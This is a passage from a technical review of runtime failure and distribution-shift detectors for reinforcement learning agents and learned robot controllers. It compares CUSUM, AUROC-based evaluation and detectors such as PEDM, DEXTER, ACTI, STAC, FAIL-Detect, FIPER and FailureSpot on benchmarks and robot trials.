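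The results for physical changes were more mixed. With a longer pole in Pendulum, many rewards fell, but those with the largest weights rose slightly, so the weighted sum failed to detect the deterioration. The variant for partial faults worked for stronger gravity in HalfCheetah but not for the longer pole. With a shorter pole, the new tests raised an alarm even though the average reward had risen. Greenberg and Mannor count this as an advantage because it can reveal a small change before it grows, but an operator who cares about total reward would call it a false alarm.

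Their most dependable test runs the plain average, Hotelling's test and the partial-fault variant in parallel under a shared false-alarm limit. It was not far behind the best of the three in any scenario. It seems the sensible choice when nobody knows which steps a fault will affect.

CUSUM did poorly here, which is the first sign of a conflict with the theory that it is the fastest possible test. However, it received unweighted rewards, in which the noisiest steps obscure the rest. It might have done much better with weighted rewards, but the six tests in the comparison did not include that version.

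### Predicting one step ahead or twenty

Many tasks outside simulators have no reward to monitor. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) instead monitored errors in predicting the agent's observations. They covered seven simulated machines and eight kinds of fault, four in the sensors and four in the physics, each starting at a random step. They left out faults that would soon make the agent fall or crash, because those are trivial to detect. In the lunar-landing task, for example, the remaining faults lowered the average reward from 213.5 to between 81 and 186.

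The monitor predicts the observation Δ steps ahead and later compares the prediction with what happened. A larger Δ makes slow faults easier to detect. If a sensor reading drifts by 0.01 per step, a one-step prediction is wrong by only about 0.01, because it starts from a reading that has already drifted. A 20-step prediction is wrong by about 0.2.

Danesh and Fern state that Δ also sets a lower limit on the detection delay, but their formula seems to allow shorter delays. The score at each step uses a prediction made Δ steps earlier. When a sensor suddenly fails, the first faulty reading is therefore compared with a prediction made before the fault, and the score can rise at once. A slow fault does need Δ steps to have its full effect, and predictions further ahead are less accurate even in normal operation.

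In their tests, prediction horizons of 1, 10 and 20 steps separated normal from faulty steps about equally well on average, and the longer ones did better on slow sensor drift. To raise alarms, they fed the prediction errors to a CUSUM and reported one threshold and one slack value for all seven machines. The machines have between 4 and 28 sensor readings, and their errors are unlikely to be the same size, so one threshold probably gives each machine a different false-alarm rate.

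### AUROC, a measure without a clock

Most of these comparisons use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of faulty steps that score above each alarm threshold against the share of normal steps that do. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the score is no better than chance.

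AUROC lets researchers compare scores without choosing a threshold, but it ignores the order in which the scores arrive. For example, if 234 of 334 faulty steps score higher than any normal step and the other 100 look normal, the AUROC is (234 + 50)/334, or 0.85. With the same AUROC, a monitor could raise the alarm immediately if those 100 steps came last, but would raise it at least 100 steps late (five seconds in the car) if they came first.

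### Noise that changes only in its timing

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests with errors that persist over time, like those caused by dust on a lens. Most benchmarks inject errors that are independent from step to step. The researchers trained agents with independent noise in every run. In the tests, the noise became correlated over time at a random step, with a coefficient of 0.95 between neighbouring steps or between steps two apart, while its size stayed the same.

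The strongest published detector at the time, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), was barely better than chance at detecting this change. PEDM uses several networks to predict the next observation from the current one and the action, and its score is the smallest error among their predictions. Its average AUROC was 0.59 when the noise affected the agent's observations and 0.57 when it affected the state of the machine.

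Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER, which analyses the last ten steps together. It calculates many statistics for each sensor, such as peaks and autocorrelations, and passes them to an isolation forest. This algorithm splits the data at random until each point is alone, and points that need few splits count as unusual. DEXTER had the best AUROC in 28 of the 30 settings with noise in the observations or the state.

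DEXTER+C adds up DEXTER's scores with a CUSUM, using a threshold meant to give a false alarm in 1% of normal runs. When the noise affected observations in the cart-pole task, it raised an alarm after 13 to 23 steps, while a PEDM with a CUSUM added took 79 to 199. DEXTER+C was much slower on Reacher, a simulated arm, where in one setting it took 197 steps out of about 200.

Two details of this CUSUM are worth changing. It subtracts the average normal score but no slack, so the sum does not tend to fall during normal running. With independent scores and runs of 200 steps, limiting false alarms to 1% would delay detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by about 40 steps, compared with about 16 with a slack of 0.5. The published procedure for setting the threshold also omits the reset at zero that the monitor applies in use, which by a rough calculation doubles the false-alarm rate from 1%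 to 2%.

On more ordinary faults, the results depended on severity. When a large constant was added to every cart-pole action, PEDM with CUSUM raised the alarm after 1.1 steps and DEXTER+C after 52.8. With a small constant, PEDM still ranked the steps better, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.76, but it raised no alarm in 200 steps, while DEXTER+C raised one after 44.

### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

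This conflict between ranking and alarms is even clearer in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (July 2026). They compared eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, in which an agent lands a spacecraft using three engines. Each observation has eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt. They fitted every detector to 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs per fault, each up to 500 steps long. The fault always began at step 166, which left at most 334 steps for detection.

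Five of the faults, including sensor noise and delayed readings, alter the recording after the run. The other four act on the spacecraft during the run: an engine command that sticks, a constant change in how far the spacecraft moves at each step, the same change only when the main engine fires, and a change that builds up over 200 steps.

Mittag and colleagues calculated AUROC by comparing the scores after each fault began with scores from the same steps of a run with the same seed but no fault. The table gives averages over the nine faults.

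| Detector | What its score measures | AUROC | Mean delay in steps (maximum 334) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next observation | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics over recent steps | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | Rarity of the observation | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Disagreement between predicting networks | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.705 | 130.3 |
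| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average observation | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | How fast neighbouring paths separate | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation from the normal mean | 0.495 | 145.5 |

PEDM had the best AUROC but the longest detection delay. CUSUM, which is optimal in theory, ranked faulty steps against normal ones no better than chance. It wasn't the best detector even for the gradual fault, although engineers usually recommend it for gradual changes.

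The results varied widely between faults. Time-series features detected sensor noise, missing readings and shuffled readings within about one step, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. When readings arrived late, no detector had an AUROC above 0.70. When the change applied only while the main engine fired, PEDM had the best AUROC, 0.636, but raised no alarm in any of the 20 runs.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For the constant change in movement, PEDM's AUROC was 0.927, but a threshold low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps would also flag 17% of normal ones, or more than three false alarms a second at 20 steps a second.

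### Why CUSUM's optimality survives

The optimality theorems of Lorden and Moustakides concern worst-case delay and average run length, which AUROC does not measure. CUSUM would still have a very high AUROC under the conditions of those theorems. If independent scores shifted permanently by one standard deviation, the sum would rise above its normal range within a few steps and stay there for the rest of the 334 steps, giving an AUROC close to 1. The AUROC of 0.495 on the lander therefore means that the conditions did not hold there.

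The most important problem is that scores drift even within a normal run. A spacecraft high above the ground moves differently from one about to touch down, so a monitor that compares both with a single mean will signal a change where there is none. Mittag and colleagues measured this effect by labelling every step after step 166 as faulty in runs that had no fault. A sound score should then have an AUROC of about 0.5, but CUSUM had 0.637 and Lyapunov divergence had 0.812. CUSUM is especially vulnerable because it adds up small, persistent deviations whatever their cause. Its sum can be high late in a normal run, so comparing it with the sum in a faulty run reveals little.

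Some of the faults also leave CUSUM nothing to add up. Late readings are still normal readings, so their average barely changes.

The delays are not a fair comparison either, because the detectors' thresholds are set by different rules. PEDM's threshold is the highest score in a held-out set of normal data, whereas most of the others use a high percentile. The detectors therefore have different false-alarm rates, and a detector with more false alarms tends to have a shorter delay. On the main-engine fault, CUSUM had the shortest delay of the eight, at 145.9 steps, but its alarms were probably accidental, since its AUROC was 0.470 and chance level is 0.5.

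PEDM's long delay is roughly what theory predicts for a strict threshold on single scores. For independent Gaussian scores, an AUROC of 0.874 corresponds to a shift of 1.6 standard deviations. With an average run length of 100,000 steps, the single-score rule would take about 240 steps to detect this shift, and a CUSUM on the same scores would take about nine. The benchmark does not include PEDM with CUSUM. CUSUM can perform worse on real scores than on Gaussian ones, as the cart-pole result for PEDM with CUSUM showed, although that version had no slack.

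Mittag and colleagues count a missed alarm as a delay of 334 steps. A mean delay of 167 steps could therefore come from a detector that always takes 167 steps or from one that detects half the faults immediately and misses the rest, a difference that would matter to an engineer. The convention also caps the mean delay, so detectors that miss many faults look faster than they are.

The CUSUM in the benchmark is still not a good monitor. It shows that accumulating evidence is of little use if the underlying score drifts in normal running or doesn't respond to the fault.

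### More machines and a common threshold rule

The same team repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). They tested 15 detectors on six tasks with ten separately trained agents each, and chose the severity of the faults before looking at any detector's results. The main comparison covers the four faults they could control in all six tasks: sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator.

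They also set every threshold except DEXTER+C's at the level that 5% of normal steps exceed. DEXTER+C's threshold is the level that the highest sum reaches in 5% of normal runs.

| Detector | AUROC | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI (the new detector) | 0.958 | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| Single-network prediction error | 0.911 | 11.8 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46.4 |
| DEXTER+C | 0.900 | 131.8 |
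| CUSUM | 0.740 | 182.5 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.630 | 225.3 |

As in the July benchmark, CUSUM on raw observations was a poor choice. Its AUROC is now well above chance, but only two detectors did worse, and only one was slower. CUSUM's results also differ between tasks in a way that supports the explanation about drift. Its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.88 for the three running and walking machines, which repeat the same gait for most of a run, but between 0.59 and 0.64 for the lander, a swinging double pendulum and a video game. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.

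PEDM's delay fell from 271.9 steps to 12.5. The tasks and faults are different, but the lower threshold probably explains much of the drop, and it also causes frequent false alarms. If 5% of normal steps exceed the threshold, a monitor running 20 times a second would flag one normal step per second on average. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would have a mean delay of 19 steps. Delays of 11 or 12 steps are therefore less impressive than they look, although real false alarms tend to cluster, which lengthens the wait for a chance alarm.

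The different threshold rules also explain much of the gap in detection time between DEXTER and DEXTER+C, the version with CUSUM. Nasvytis and colleagues claimed that DEXTER+C needs far fewer steps to detect a change, but they published detection times only for detectors with CUSUM. In the newer study, DEXTER+C is almost three times slower than plain DEXTER. However, plain DEXTER exceeds its threshold on about 5% of the steps in normal running, or 25 to 50 times in a run of 500 to 1,000 steps, while DEXTER+C should raise no alarm in about 95% of normal runs. A fair test would give both the same average run length before a false alarm, and neither study does this.

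DEXTER was also slow, taking between 4 and 117 milliseconds to score a step, depending on the number of sensor values. At the upper end, it could not keep up with a controller that acts every 50 milliseconds. PEDM typically took 0.2 milliseconds and ACTI less than 0.002.

ACTI uses two networks. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next one. The score compares the probability of the observed step under each network. A version without the backward network had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised the alarm about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version.

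ACTI's advantage came mostly from how it processes the score. At each step, it subtracts the normal mean and divides by the normal standard deviation for that point in the run. Compared with using one mean and standard deviation for the whole run, this reduced the delay by about 16 steps for faults of medium severity. This normalization resembles the method Greenberg and Mannor applied to rewards in 2021, but is simpler because it ignores correlations between steps. ACTI then averages the result over the last 20 steps, which raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but also increased the delay from 2.2 steps to 6.2. Accumulating evidence therefore helps with ranking once the score no longer drifts in normal running.

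### What the injected faults leave out

Correcting for the step number only works if runs resemble each other step by step. A simulated cheetah that always starts from the same position has a typical reward at step 300, but a car in traffic could be in a very different situation at that step on each drive. An engineer could correct for something like speed or road type instead, but none of these studies tests that.

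The selection of faults is also narrow. Mittag and colleagues considered 54 combinations of task and fault, but 15 failed their checks, for example because the fault's effect didn't grow steadily with its severity. Gradual drift passed in only three of the six tasks and is missing from the main results. On the lander, the best AUROC for gradual drift was 0.729, and CUSUM's was 0.501. The evidence on slow wear, one of the main reasons to use a sequential test, is therefore limited and not very encouraging.

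Three of the four faults in the main comparison changed only the recording. The agent never received the corrupted readings, so it flew or ran exactly as before. These results show how well a detector recognises bad data, but not how feedback between controller and machine would amplify or hide the fault.

In all five studies the change lasts until the end of the test, which is their largest gap for evaluating a drift monitor. The benchmarks contain no disturbances that end harmlessly, so a detector that raised an alarm at every two-second burst of low sun would score no worse. The software behind OOD-RL-Bench lets an experimenter set the step at which a fault stops, so a test with both lasting and temporary disturbances would take little extra work.

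## Robot trials that test whether successive action plans agree

Many of the robots in recent trials have a controller that plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first few, and then plans again from a fresh observation. These successive plans give a monitor a new kind of data to check.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, studied controllers that plan 16 actions at a time. In most of their tasks, the robot executes 4 of these before it plans again, so actions 5 to 16 of one plan cover the same moments as actions 1 to 12 of the next. The two plans should agree on these moments if events unfold as expected, so repeated disagreement probably means that something is going wrong.

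Simply comparing two plans is not enough, because these controllers are diffusion policies. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and turns it into a plan through many small corrections, 100 in these trials. It learns from human demonstrations, and people do the same task in different ways, so it can produce very different plans from the same observation.

### Comparing batches of plans

Agia and colleagues call their test STAC, for statistical temporal action consistency. At each planning step, the controller generates a batch of 32 or 256 plans, depending on the task, although the robot executes only one. STAC takes the parts of the old and new batches that cover the same moments and measures the distance between them. One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

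D = (mean similarity within the old batch) + (mean similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (mean similarity between the batches)

The similarity of two plans is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

Suppose that every plan passes an obstacle clearly on the left or clearly on the right, so that the similarity is 1 for the same side and 0 for opposite sides. If a share p of the old batch and a share q of the new batch go left, the formula reduces to

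D = 2(p − q)²

When both batches are evenly split between left and right, D is 0, even though two plans picked at random would disagree half the time. STAC therefore does not flag a legitimate choice between two routes. If the whole batch switches from left to right, D is 2.

The robot eventually has to choose a side. When a batch split evenly between left and right is followed by one that is all left, D is 0.5, although nothing has gone wrong. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, identify this as a weakness of STAC in tasks with many such choices. These choices also occur in successful calibration runs and raise the alarm threshold, which probably makes real faults harder to detect.

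### A sum that never resets

STAC adds up the distances as the run proceeds and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from successful runs. Like CUSUM, the running total can reveal jitter that is only slightly worse than usual at each step.

Unlike CUSUM's sum, STAC's total never falls, and this has a large effect on the delay. Suppose that the distance averages c per plan in normal running and that successful runs last H plans. The threshold is then roughly cH (the 95th percentile is somewhat higher). If a fault at plan s multiplies the distance by r, the total at a later plan t is cs + rc(t − s). It reaches the threshold at

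t = s + (H − s)/r

The delay is therefore (H − s)/r, which is longest for a fault at the start of the run. The next table applies the formula to runs of 30 plans, with one plan every 0.8 seconds.

| Fault begins | Delay if the distance triples | Delay if the distance rises by half |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Halfway through | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| After 27 of 30 plans | 0.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |

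With CUSUM, the delay would depend on the size of the fault but hardly at all on when it began.

The formula also puts the alarm at plan H when r = 1, which means no fault. A run that takes longer than usual will therefore eventually raise an alarm even if its plans agree well. Failed runs often continue until the time limit, so STAC can detect many of them just because they are long.

The total also includes the effect of every brief disturbance. If someone's hand blocks the camera early in a run and the distance is five times its normal size for three plans, those three plans add as much to the total as 15 normal ones. The alarm then comes at about plan 18 of 30, even if the robot has behaved normally since the hand moved away.

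### Closing a box and pushing a chair

Agia and colleagues tested STAC in simulation on a task called Close Box, in which two mobile robot arms have 24 seconds to fold in the three lids of a box. They set its alarm threshold using 50 successful runs. With boxes like those in training, the controller succeeded in 91% of runs. STAC detected all the failures, on average 7.2 seconds into the run, and gave false alarms in 6% of successful runs.

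They then changed the size of the box, and the success rate fell to 41%. The table compares STAC with three other scores under this condition. All four methods add up their scores over the run and use the same threshold rule.

| Score | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Mean alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 7% | 14.7 s |
| Distance from the executed plan to the nearest new plan | 100% | 73% | 12.4 s |
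| Spread of the plans in one batch | 28% | 0% | 17.3 s |
| Unfamiliarity of the observation | 100% | 100% | 1.6 s |

The monitor in the last row treats anything unusual as unsafe, so it raised an alarm in every run with a changed box, even those in which the robot closed the box. STAC did much better because it responds to what the controller does with the unfamiliar box. Over normal and changed boxes together, STAC had an accuracy of 96%, but a score based on how well the diffusion network could reconstruct its own plans did almost as well, at 95%.

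In the real-robot test, Push Chair, a one-armed mobile robot had to tuck a chair under a table. The controller learned the task from 15 videos of people. It usually failed when the chair turned to one side as the robot pushed it. Agia and colleagues calibrated STAC on 10 successful runs and tested it on 10 successes and 10 failures, this time using an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance. STAC detected 8 of the 10 failures, after 9.8 seconds on average, and gave one false alarm.

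With so few runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97% (at 95% confidence). The nearest-plan score detected 7 failures and gave 2 false alarms, so on the robot STAC detected only one more failure and gave one fewer false alarm. The alarm times in both tasks are measured from the start of the run, because nobody marked when each failure began, so they don't show how long STAC took to react.

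### Consistent but wrong

A controller can fail even when its successive plans agree. In the simulated Cover Object task, two arms must lay a blanket over a box, and they usually fail by letting go of the blanket too early. Agia and colleagues collected failures of this kind from Cover Object and a version of Close Box, and STAC detected only 44% of them. No threshold would solve this problem, because STAC measures disagreement between successive plans, and a smooth, steady mistake produces none.

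To fix this, they added a second monitor that tracks the task itself. It sends a video of the run so far, at about one image per second, to a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images. The prompt describes the task and gives the elapsed time and the time limit. The model first writes questions about what the robot and the objects are doing, then answers them, and finally classifies the run as "ok" or "failure". They combined this monitor with STAC and called the result Sentinel. Either part can raise the alarm.

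Sentinel detected 93% of the consistent failures, with a 7% increase in false alarms. On Push Chair, the video check alone detected 9 of the 10 failures with no false alarms, but its average alarm time was 12.9 seconds. Sentinel detected all 10 with an average alarm time of 9.6 seconds and one false alarm. Video was essential, since the model classified every Close Box run as a failure when it received only the latest image.

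However, adding the video check lowered overall accuracy from 96% to 91% in the main Close Box test, where most failures were erratic. Accuracy fell because STAC already detected nearly all the failures and the video check added false alarms.

The check was also slow. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that Agia and colleagues used for most of these tests, took 14 seconds on average to respond, while a Cover Object run lasts only 13. The published alarm times appear to leave out this wait, since the single-image version has an average alarm time of 23.2 seconds in runs that last at most 24. These figures are from 2024, and a faster model would reduce the wait. Agia and colleagues consider a slow check acceptable because a robot that stalls or drifts off task does not need immediate intervention. This is reasonable for a robot covering a box with a blanket, but a car steering steadily towards an obstacle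 needs intervention at once.

### A limit that changes during the run

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute present FAIL-Detect, which compares the current score with a limit that varies from step to step instead of adding up scores. This suits tasks in which normal scores change as the work proceeds. Suppose the score is usually about 2 while the arms approach a towel and about 10 while they fold it. A constant threshold has to be above 10, so it would miss a score of 6 during the approach. A limit that follows the normal pattern can detect it.

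To build this limit, a time-varying conformal band, Xu and colleagues divide the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score μ at each step t and a scale s, which can allow more room at steps where normal scores vary more. For each run in the second group, they find the largest value of (score − μ)/s at any step. The 95th percentile of these values is h, and the limit is

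limit at step t = μ(t) + h · s(t)

Each run in the second group contributes one number, taken from its worst moment. The conformal calibration therefore uses whole runs, so dependence between steps within a run does not invalidate it.

Xu and colleagues tried many scores with this band. The best overall, logpZO, is computed from observations alone, without the plans. A network learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into Gaussian noise. The score is the squared distance of the network's output from zero, which tends to be unusually large when an observation is unfamiliar.

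Xu and colleagues could compare FAIL-Detect with STAC only in simulation, because STAC was too slow for their robots on the hardware they used. STAC took 1.45 seconds per planning step in simulation because it needs 256 plans, while FAIL-Detect's logpZO score took 0.04 seconds or less. Agia and colleagues, however, describe STAC's computational overhead as negligible.

The simulated results also support the formula for a sum that never resets. Xu and colleagues ran STAC once with its original constant threshold and once with a time-varying band. The next table gives the average alarm times, in simulation steps, for four tasks under normal conditions.

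| Task | Average time to complete the task | Alarm with constant threshold | Alarm with time-varying band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a square nut on a peg | 151 | 352 | 119 |
| Pass a hammer between two arms | 469 | 655 | 313 |
| Assemble a frame | 480 | 662 | 295 |
| Move a can to another bin | 116 | 384 | 306 |

With the constant threshold, alarms came on average well after a successful run would have ended, as we would expect if many were caused by the length of the run. A band, which sets a limit for each step, can remove the extra delay in detecting faults that begin early. If the limit on the total distance is the normal total at that step plus a fixed margin m, a fault that multiplies the distance by r raises an alarm after about m/((r − 1)c) plans, whenever it begins, where c is the normal distance per plan.

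Earlier alarms did not always mean better detection. In the can task, where 98% of runs succeeded, the published accuracy measure depends almost entirely on the share of failures detected. That measure implies that STAC detected about 30% of failures with the constant threshold and about 20% with the band.

### Folding a towel and cleaning up a spill

Xu and colleagues used two fixed robot arms. In one task, the arms fold a red towel twice and push it to a corner of the table. In the other, one arm stands a fallen cup upright while the other wipes up the spill. They made both tasks harder, for example by crumpling the towel and placing a blue spatula beside it, or by supplying a green cloth when the training data contained only white and grey ones. They ran each condition 20 or 50 times.

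The best balanced accuracy in each condition averaged about 74%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failed runs detected and the share of successful runs without an alarm, so random guessing gives 50%. The 74% slightly overstates the accuracy an engineer could expect, because the best-performing score varied between conditions and an engineer would have to choose one beforehand. logpZO performed best in 7 of 12 comparisons, and on average it raised an alarm well before a successful run would have ended.

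False alarms were the main problem. When Xu and colleagues set the band from runs in normal conditions and then changed the starting conditions, most of the methods did worse, and some raised an alarm in nearly every successful run. The same approach had worked in simulation, where the change was a camera moved up by 10 centimetres. Setting the band from successful runs in the changed conditions helped on the robots, but this requires knowing in advance what will change. They suggest that some of these successes were slow and jerky enough to count as failures. That may be true, but if the towel ended up folded, an operator would still consider the alarm false.

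In one robot test, which resembles a transient disturbance, a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold. The robot could sometimes recover because some of its training examples included recoveries. FAIL-Detect has no persistence rule, so a single score above the band classifies the run as a failure, even if the score jumps when the towel moves and returns to normal a moment later. The only allowance for brief jumps is the width of the band, which depends on the worst moments in the calibration runs.

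### Two scores that must both alarm

FIPER, a method by Römer and colleagues, is less sensitive to brief spikes in its scores. It sums each of two scores over a sliding window of recent plans and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their limits at the same time.

The first score measures how unfamiliar the observation is. It uses two networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns to copy the first network's output on observations from successful runs. The copy tends to be poor on unfamiliar observations, and the score is the size of the error.

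The second score measures how undecided the controller is. FIPER generates a batch of plans, divides the space around the robot's hand into cells, and counts how many plans put the hand in each cell at each future moment. If p is the share of plans in a cell, the entropy at that moment is

E = −Σ p log₂ p

The score is the sum of the entropy, E, over all the moments in the plan. If every plan takes the same route, E is 0. If the plans split evenly between two clear routes, E is 1, however far apart the routes are. If they scatter evenly over eight cells, E is 3. When the robot commits to one of two routes, E falls from 1 to 0, whereas STAC's distance rises.

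Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on a robot arm that folds a rope into a pretzel and on the Push Chair recordings from Agia and colleagues. Each task had 10 calibration runs and 20 test runs. In some of the pretzel runs, they twisted the rope about its own axis before the start. The twist was invisible in the first images and had a visible effect only when the robot laid the rope down and the rope sprang back.

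The alarm times in the table are fractions of the longest allowed run. The percentages are averages over ten threshold settings, and over repeated training for the methods that learn a score, so they don't correspond to whole numbers of runs.

| Task and method | Failed runs detected | Successful runs with a false alarm | Mean alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretzel, STAC | 69% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Pretzel, logpZO | 54% | 24% | 0.24 |
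| Pretzel, entropy alone | 100% | 36% | 0.13 |
| Pretzel, FIPER | 100% | 30% | 0.33 |
| Push Chair, STAC | 100% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Push Chair, logpZO | 100% | 17% | 0.26 |
| Push Chair, entropy alone | 100% | 40% | 0.23 |
| Push Chair, FIPER | 100% | 7% | 0.27 |

The second score helps more on some tasks than on others. On the chair task, it cut false alarms from 40% to 7% and delayed the alarm by about one plan. On the rope task, it removed few false alarms and delayed the alarm from about plan 9 to plan 23 of 70. An engineer who only had the rope task might sensibly use the entropy score alone.

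The figures in the comparison with STAC are all somewhat optimistic, because Römer and colleagues chose each method's window length and type of threshold by its performance on the test runs. STAC did best with a window of 15 plans, whereas the original method sums over the whole run. In a separate comparison, they found that summing over the whole run could raise accuracy but made alarms much later. They attribute the gain mainly to failed runs being longer. The change of window may help explain why Agia and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, while Römer and colleagues report 71% on the same recordings.

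Römer and colleagues also tried using only the latest score. Alarms came slightly earlier, but most successful runs triggered a false one. The test used a looser threshold, set separately for each step, so every step added another chance of a false alarm. The result is not clear evidence against FAIL-Detect's use of a single crossing, because the band that Xu and colleagues use limits false alarms over the whole run.

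FIPER totals its scores over a window of recent plans, so a brief disturbance affects the totals only temporarily. If a hand in front of the camera raises one score to five times its normal size for three plans, the total over 25 plans rises by about half and returns to normal once those plans have left the window. Even before then, FIPER raises an alarm only if the other total is also too high. But the best windows for FIPER were 25 and 50 plans long, and no Push Chair run lasted more than 22 plans. In that task, FIPER therefore added up scores over the entire run, as STAC originally did, so dropping old scores cannot explain its good result.

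Because both scores must alarm, FIPER can miss a failure in which every plan in the batch makes the same mistake. If this happens in an unfamiliar scene, the observation score is high but the entropy is close to zero, so FIPER raises no alarm. STAC also misses this kind of consistent failure. FIPER still detected 91% of failures across its five tasks, which suggests that most failures in those tasks involved some indecision. Allowing either score to trigger the alarm would catch the consistent failures in unfamiliar scenes, but the best version of that rule raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs.

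### What the false-alarm limit covers

STAC, FAIL-Detect and FIPER give a similar guarantee. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, the probability that it triggers an alarm at any point is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores do, so limiting the false-alarm probability of either score is enough to limit FIPER's.

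The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Agia et al. and Römer et al. both point out that guaranteeing detection would require calibrating on failed runs, which their methods are designed to avoid.

It also requires enough calibration runs. With n runs, the strictest usable threshold is the highest score among them, and a new successful run exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1). A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 runs. With 10, as on the chair and the pretzel, the lowest possible limit is about 9%. That figure is an average over all the sets of 10 runs that the researchers might have recorded. Any one set has about a one in nine chance of giving a true false-alarm rate above 20%.

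The guarantee does not cover FIPER's best results, because they use the looser threshold. With that threshold, FIPER detected 91% of failures across all five tasks and gave false alarms in 35% of successful runs, and its average alarm came at 0.30 of the length of the longest run. With the guaranteed band, it detected 72% of failures and gave false alarms in 16% of successful runs, and its average alarm came later, at 0.47. The 16% rate is still above the researchers' targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%, probably mainly because most of the test runs took place in changed conditions. The researchers also trained the observation score on the same runs they used to set the limits, which the proof does not strictly allow.

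This restriction matters in practice because changed conditions are the usual reason to install a monitor. Agia (2026) writes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* that even the most capable robot controllers remain sensitive to the shape and position of objects, the lighting and the wording of instructions. He adds that a change too small to notice can push a controller outside the conditions it handles reliably. An operator may then have no way of knowing that the guarantee no longer applies.

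## Robot trials that label when the failure began

The trials with the chair and the towel recorded whether each run succeeded, but not when a failed run went wrong, so their alarm times are measured from the start of the run. Suppose a robot works normally for 12 seconds, drops a cup, and runs out of time at second 20. An alarm at second 13 has a delay of one second, and an alarm at second 3 is a false alarm. But if the only label is "failed", the alarm at second 3 counts as a correct detection, and a faster one than the alarm at second 13.

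This label also causes errors in detectors that learn from failed runs. SAFE, an earlier detector of this kind, treats every step of a failed run as an example of failure, including the 12 normal seconds. Park, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in simulation in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*. They trained one detector with the run's label on every step. They trained another by requiring only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest in a successful one, and that scores be higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The second detector's balanced accuracy was about 19 percentage points higher on both controllers they tested.

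### Controllers that follow instructions

The controllers in these trials are mostly vision-language-action models. These take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output the robot's next actions. Developers usually start from a network trained on images and text and train it further on recorded robot movements, so a single controller can attempt many tasks. One of these models, OpenVLA, produces one action at a time, while another, π0, plans 50 actions and executes 5 of them before planning again.

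The network computes its internal activations anyway, so a small detector can read them at almost no extra cost.

### Marking onset and recovery

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) reviewed 1,500 simulated runs frame by frame. Three models (OpenVLA, π0 and a variant called π0-FAST) had each attempted ten long household tasks, 50 times per task. They marked the onset of failure as the first step at which the robot clearly departs from its task, for instance by missing an object, getting stuck, standing idle or waving about in free space. If the robot then returned to the task and completed it, they also marked the step at which it recovered.

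In a recovered run, only the steps between onset and recovery count as failure, while in a failed run every step from the first departure to the end counts. The rule for failed runs can put the onset too early. If a robot fumbles a cup, picks it up again and later fails to open a drawer, all the normal work between picking up the cup and failing at the drawer counts as failure.

This labelling is slow, so FailureSpot uses it for only 15% of the runs. That is about 14 or 23 runs, depending on which of the paper's two descriptions is right. The detector is a small network that takes the model's activations as input. It first learns to predict a rough score, calculated from how much successive plans disagree and how large the planned movements are. Ma and colleagues then label the runs in which the detector's output is least certain and continue training with those labels.

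The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing failure steps from normal steps on seven tasks left out of the detectors' training. For SAFE and for training on onset labels alone, it gives the score of the better of two network types.

| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FailureSpot, feed-forward network | 0.905 | 0.858 | 0.630 |
| FailureSpot, recurrent network | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.665 |
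| The same number of onset labels, without the rough score | 0.707 | 0.786 | 0.450 |
| SAFE | 0.766 | 0.819 | 0.677 |
| STAC, simplified to one plan per step | 0.642 | 0.839 | not applicable |

FailureSpot has a large lead on π0 and a small one on π0-FAST. On OpenVLA, SAFE is slightly ahead.

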